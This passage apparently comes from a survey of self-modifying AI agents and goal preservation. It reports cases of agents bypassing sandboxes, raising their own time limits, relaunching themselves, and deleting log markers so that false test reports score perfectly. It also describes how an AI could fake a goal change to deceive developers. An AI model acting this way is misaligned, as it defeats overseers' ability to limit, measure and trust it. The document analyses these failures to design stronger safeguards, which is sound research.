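Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero in the same analysis recovers the theorem about perfect agents. In this version the equality holds with probability 1, so it is not guaranteed for observations to which the agent assigned probability 0.

### Changing a goal to get a better deal

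Sometimes an agent that foresees everything and judges by its present goal should still change the goal. Omohundro mentioned three such cases, two of them obscure. In the first, the agent's utility function rewards it for storing a different function. In the second, the function is so large that deleting the parts the agent doesn't expect to use saves valuable memory. In the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent deters others from harming it by coming to value retribution for its own sake and showing them that it does.

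Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy something worth 50 to an agent unless it pays 10. The agent does better to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will make the threat. If the agent first changes its measure of success so that paying counts as a loss of 1,000, and the blackmailer can verify the change, the threat becomes pointless and the agent saves 10 by its original measure. But if someone threatens it anyway, it will refuse and lose 50. If the threat was otherwise certain, the change is worth making as long as the chance of a threat afterwards is below 20%.

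This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it breaks one of the conditions. The agent's observations now depend directly on its modifications, since other people read its code and respond to what they find. But it does mean that an agent that judges each change by its old utility function won't always keep that function. An acceptance test could correctly approve the replacement, much as a Gödel machine may replace its utility function if doing so scores higher under the current one. The test would then judge every later change by the new function.

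Developers might be able to give an AI a reason to change its own goal. Imagine an AI that values only paperclips, and developers who will delete it if they discover that. If it pretended to have changed its goal and fooled them, it could make 100 paperclips. If it really adopted a goal that also gave weight to human welfare, they would let it run and it would make 40. By its original goal, the real change is better only if a lie has less than a 40% chance of success, so the developers' inspection has to catch more than 60% of lies. Once the AI had really changed, Omohundro's argument implies that it would protect the new goal, which would help the developers. But they would have to tell a real change from a pretended one, and nobody can yet read the goals of a large neural network reliably enough for that.

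Bargaining could also leave AIs with goals that nobody wanted. If many AIs competed for resources, each might gain by giving up a little of its goal to become a more attractive partner or a more frightening enemy. After enough rounds, their goals might depend mostly on what works in negotiation, however carefully people had chosen the original ones. This is speculative, and it requires agents that can verify each other's goals.

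### Whether this applies to language models

All these results are about agents that compare possible futures using a single function. Developers don't write such a function into a language model. They train it by adjusting its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and whatever goals it has are implicit in the resulting weights. The model doesn't choose those adjustments. Everitt and colleagues exclude this kind of learning from their definition of self-modification, because a program that updates itself by a fixed learning rule follows one policy throughout. Whether a model would protect its goals becomes a question when it can influence its own training, edit the software around it or help build its successor.

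Some evidence suggests that models have preferences a utility function could describe. *Utility Engineering* reports that independently sampled preferences of current language models were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. This makes the formal results more relevant than they would be if the answers were haphazard. But a model can rank described outcomes consistently without choosing actions to bring about the ones it ranks highest. For the formal results to apply, it would have to choose actions that way and use the same ranking when deciding whether to change itself.

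The forum discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* includes the suggestion that more capable agents face stronger pressures to maximize a consistent utility function. People have goals but only partly behave as if they were maximizing such a function, and AIs of about human ability might be similar. This seems plausible, and if it is right, Omohundro's argument would apply better to much more capable systems than to present ones.

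A model's apparent aim also depends on its instructions, and goal preservation requires an aim that stays the same. Suppose a coding agent's task in one session is to make tests pass, and it can edit an instruction file that later sessions will read. The task may give it a reason to write down whatever helps with the tests, but no reason to keep a security rule that only a later session will need. The agent might delete that rule to shorten the file. Such an agent is closer to the ignorant agent than to the realistic one. The quality of today's agents' choices also varies, and nobody knows a value of $\varepsilon$ that limits their errors, so even the worst-case guarantee for imperfect agents isn't available.

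Developers have more control over the program around the model, which runs candidate versions and keeps the better one. They can have this program score both versions with the earlier evaluation code, even if they don't know whether the model has a utility function.

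## What self-modifying systems have done to their measures and limits

Since 2023, researchers have built self-modifying agents around language models and recorded what happened to the code that scored or limited them. People often confuse three different failures in these records. An agent can edit its limit, its measure or the record that the measure relies on, as EURISKO's H59 did when it claimed credit for other rules' discoveries. An agent can exploit a flaw in a measure that it can't edit, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did on some of METR's tasks. Or an agent can become less safe while its score stays accurate, because the score doesn't cover safety. A protected core should prevent edits to whatever it contains, but it doesn't prevent the other two failures.

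### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) applied a code-improving program to its own code. The program, called an improver, prompts a language model for better versions of some code and returns the version that scores highest. The improver could change completely from one round to the next, but the language model, the tasks and the scoring functions stayed the same.

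An improver's score was its average result on a set of $n$ tasks:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\big(I(u_i, s_i, L)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the improver, $L$ is the language model, $s_i$ is a first attempt at task $i$, and $u_i$ is the function that scores attempts at that task. In round $t$, the current improver works on itself, with $\hat{u}$ as the score to raise:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

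The main task was to find a hidden rule for labeling strings of ten bits, given examples with some wrong labels. With GPT-4, the average score on new problems across five runs rose over the first few rounds. With GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. One improver that GPT-4 produced also did better than the original on five other tasks, including random logic problems, where it scored 75% and the original scored 21%.

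The researchers limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function. When they didn't strictly enforce these limits, most programs stayed within them at first. But programs that exceeded the limits scored better, so the improver selected those. Ordinary search produces this result, and a counter outside the program would have prevented it. New versions also often left out the written instructions about the limits, for "simplification", and at least one proposed program tried to raise its own limits.

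To measure how often a model would remove a restriction, the researchers added a setting that made generated code run in a sandbox. They then asked for 10,000 separate improvements to the original improver and used a text search to find those that appeared to bypass the sandbox. The search flagged 0.42% of GPT-4's proposals and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. With a written warning not to change the setting, the rates were 0.46% and 0.17%, but neither increase was statistically significant.

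A rate of 0.42% is low for one proposal but not for a system that makes many. If proposals are independent, the chance that at least one bypasses the sandbox is about 34% after 100 proposals and more than 98% after 1,000.

The models may have treated the sandbox setting as something that slowed the code down, and these results don't show that they wanted to escape. When the generated code came with an explanation, the reason given was efficiency or something similar, and Zelikman and colleagues noted that a model's "intent" is ill-defined. Each proposal started from the same original, so no earlier success could have favored removing the sandbox. For a designer, the more useful finding is that a written warning had no detectable benefit. The restriction would have been much safer in the program that runs the code, where no proposal could change it.

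The experiments also produced a false score because of a fault in the measure's specification, without any editing of the measure. Some generated code returned its answers in a format that the researchers hadn't anticipated, and the scoring formula reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%. A tripwire that fires at any accuracy above 100% would have caught this error, but it would miss a flaw that turned 60% into 90%. A second scoring program, written separately, would have a better chance of exposing both. A statistical test with an error budget wouldn't help, because the false gain is large and would probably appear again on fresh data.

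### The AI Scientist's time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system, built by Sakana AI and its university partners, that carries out machine learning research. It generates an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it, at a cost of about \$15 a paper. The system could edit the code of its experiments, each of which had an intended limit of two hours. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the project, lists this limit as 7,200 seconds, along with a maximum of five experiments and four further attempts after an error.

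According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), when the system reached its two-hour time limit, it raised the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. In another case, it edited an experiment script to start itself again, and the script kept doing so until it crashed. The developers described such behavior as occasional, so these cases show that it can happen but not how often.

Here the agent edited its limit but not its measure. A timer in a separate program would have ended the experiment after two hours, regardless of the experiment's own code. The self-starting script needed a different check, because each new copy could have begun with a new two-hour limit. A tripwire on the number of running processes would probably have caught the script early.

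The developers called these attempts "sneaky", but a human programmer whose experiment ran out of time might also raise the limit, especially if nobody had explained what it was for. The system's task was to get results, and the time limit was a separate constraint in code that the system could edit. That seems enough to explain the change without assuming that the system meant to deceive anyone. Designers could have made the limit part of the task by counting only results that arrived within two hours of the original start.

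### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Unlike these two systems, the one in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was mainly a test of long-running self-modification. It replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests on programming tasks. It starts with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent can change its own prompts, tools and working methods, but not the language models it runs on or the outer loop that stores agents, scores them and selects which to modify next.

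Each iteration has five steps:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's record on a task it failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The outer loop tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

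The new agent doesn't have to score better than its parent to be kept. This makes the system more permissive than the success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that don't raise the reward rate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a low score only makes an agent less likely to become a parent. If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

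$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. With nine offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an agent with no offspring that solves only 20% of its tasks. The loop therefore keeps returning to weaker agents that it has rarely tried, in case one of them leads to a better agent.

The archive also lets people roll back to any earlier working version. But it keeps harmful versions too, and any of them could become a parent later.

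### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

The researchers ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. To save money, they first tested each new agent on 10 tasks and gave more, up to 200 on SWE-bench, only to agents that did well enough. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

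| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows how much of the gain depended on agents becoming better at modifying themselves. The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every change, and by another 11 when improved agents made the changes. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary search, though the recursive contribution was substantial. Removing the archive reduced the gain far more, because one bad change could then hold back all later ones.

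The Polyglot figures come from a small set of tasks, where the best score among many agents usually owes a little to luck. On the full benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its advantage there was probably not due to chance. But a SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so repeating each comparison in the table several times would be slow.

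The improvements look like sensible engineering. The agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best attempt. The extra attempts use more computing, so not all of the higher score reflects greater skill.

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents in new settings to find out whether the gains were specific to one benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. These results are hard to explain as exploitation of flaws in SWE-bench. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well, beating the starting agent on Polyglot by only a little over one point with two other language models.

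The design allowed for false scores, because the language model that suggested improvements could see the private tests for the failed task and could in principle have passed on the answers. The researchers read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this, but keeping the private tests from that model would have been safer than relying on inspection.

### A perfect score with the problem still there

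In a side experiment, the researchers used the same system to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out what looked like passing test results when it had run no tests. Such false reports are dangerous because people may accept untested code.

To detect false reports of tool use, the researchers had the agent's code write markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. The scoring program checked each agent on three tasks and awarded up to 2 points, the second only if it detected no false reports. The agents couldn't see the scoring functions and were told to leave the markers alone.

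In 150 iterations, one line of agents reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as deleting reports of tools that had never run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. Its last change had removed the markers the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing, but the false reports were still a problem.

Like H59, the agent tampered with the record instead of the scoring formula, so scoring the old and new versions with the same evaluation code would not have caught it. Using 3,000 tasks instead of three would not have helped either, because the detector would still have found nothing.

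The protected core was too small because it included the scoring program but not the code that wrote the log. If the outer loop had run the tools for the agent and kept its own log, the agent couldn't have removed the evidence. A tripwire could also have compared the two logs and halted the system when the agent's log showed fewer tool runs than the outer loop's. Instead, people found the problem by reading the change, which the archive had preserved. Zhang and colleagues suggested exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

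It is harder to tell whether the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the new code described the change as a move to a structured format, which is routine tidying for programmers. Such tidying could produce the change by accident, and the high score would then make that agent more likely to become a parent.

But the researchers also found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the scoring functions, a difference that accidents alone wouldn't easily explain. In those cases, the models probably used information about the measure to choose their edits. A model that has to raise a score and can see how it is calculated may treat changing the inputs as one more solution, even without a lasting goal or a wish to deceive. Hiding the scorer seems to reduce the problem, but the agent with the perfect score shows that it isn't enough.

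### Letting agents change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine suggested improvements using a fixed procedure that its designers had written for programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the language models, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

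The reported results are medians over five runs of each version of the system. In one task, agents had to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. After 100 iterations, the best hyperagents were right 71% of the time on papers kept for the final test. When the original meta agent made every change, the median was 0%. The starting agent scored 0% only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the gap between 0% and 71% overstates the improvement. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task reached 59%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from 71%.

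Another experiment tested whether meta agents had become better at making improvements. The researchers froze meta agents from earlier runs and gave them 50 iterations to improve an agent that graded solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Starting from the same simple grader, the experienced meta agents raised its score by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original meta agent's median gain was zero. This is close to the like-for-like comparison that Chen, Zhu and Zheng found missing from most studies.

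Equal numbers of iterations don't mean equal amounts of computing, because a later agent could call the language model more often within each iteration, up to a time limit. Some of the advantage may also have come from knowing how to fix the answer-format problem that again gave the simple grader a score of zero. Over 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, which wasn't a significant difference. The experience clearly gave them a head start, but there is little evidence that it let them reach a higher score in the end.

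Hyperagents also built their own checks. One detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of papers, with only 49% accuracy. After it corrected the bias, accuracy rose to 63%. Others recorded which changes had helped and which had hurt. These checks help find mistakes, but they can't replace the fixed external score because a later version can edit them. Zhang and colleagues also warned that withholding the final test tasks prevents agents from seeing the answers but doesn't stop them from gaming the scores used in training.

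In a preliminary experiment, agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The average score on two tasks was 0.49, compared with 0.43 when parents were chosen at random and 0.53 with the researchers' own rule, and none of the differences was significant. Making this rule editable could allow runaway self-change even if all scores are accurate. The newest agent chose the next parents, so an agent whose rule always favored its own descendants could have spread. A designer who makes the rule editable could give older agents a fixed minimum chance of selection, which would at least keep it possible to return to them.

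Other recent designs change when and how the judging happens. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own code as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools while solving a problem. Neither has an obvious pause between versions in which to run an acceptance test, so someone would have to build one in. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its descendants. Like the success-story algorithm, this can credit a change that helps only later, but it also takes longer to reveal a bad change.

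### Safety loss without tampering

An agent can become more dangerous without falsifying its score or changing its limits. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called such unintended harmful change "misevolution" and looked for it in agents that retrained themselves, stored memories, collected tools or revised their workflows.

Their clearest result came from changing only an agent's memory. A coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code in a separate safety test. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change, so deleting the strategies should restore the original behavior.

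Retraining had similar effects. Every model trained on data it had generated became less safe by the study's tests. The researchers tested two of them every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, and safety trended gradually downward. An agent that operated a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Reversing these changes requires a saved copy of the old weights.

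The figures for tools are worse, but harder to interpret. Agents based on leading models created or reused tools with possible security flaws in more than 76% of cases, and they failed to recognize and reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. These rates show that collecting tools is risky, but on their own they don't show that the agents had become less careful.

Some of the study's other cases are instead examples of exploited measures. A customer service agent whose past refunds had earned good ratings began offering refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent whose records favored reassurance advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Both agents repeated behavior associated with high ratings where it did harm, without altering the ratings themselves.

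The researchers tested this with 40 cases and seven models, and leading models followed the harmful pattern more than 60% of the time. Because the researchers wrote the past experiences in these cases by hand, the result shows how readily a model will follow a misleading record, but is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would accumulate one in ordinary use. Shao and colleagues also reported similar results when they simulated full conversations between agents and users.

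A fixed scoring program wouldn't have prevented the coding agent's decline in safety. The agent's score measured programming, and the study gives no evidence that the score was wrong. There also seems to be no need to assume that the agent wanted to be less safe. Its notes were about completing tasks, and they may have made completing the next request seem more important than considering whether to refuse it.

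An acceptance test that included safety would easily have caught a change this large. Given 100 harmful requests, the original agent would refuse about 99 and the later one about 54. A gradual decline is easier to miss because small permitted drops can add up, as they could under the tolerance in Sengupta's coding agent. A test can limit the total drop by comparing each version with the original instead of with the one before it. If refusals fall by 0.9 percentage points a round and the limit is a total drop of five points, the test rejects the sixth change.

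Adding a safety test also gives the search another test to exploit. If the system discards every version that fails, the survivors may include some that refuse the requests in the test but comply with similar ones elsewhere. Developers could keep a second set of requests that isn't used to choose versions, and stop the run if refusals fall on that set but not on the first. They would have to replace the second set after acting on it a few times, because each decision based on it makes it part of the selection too.
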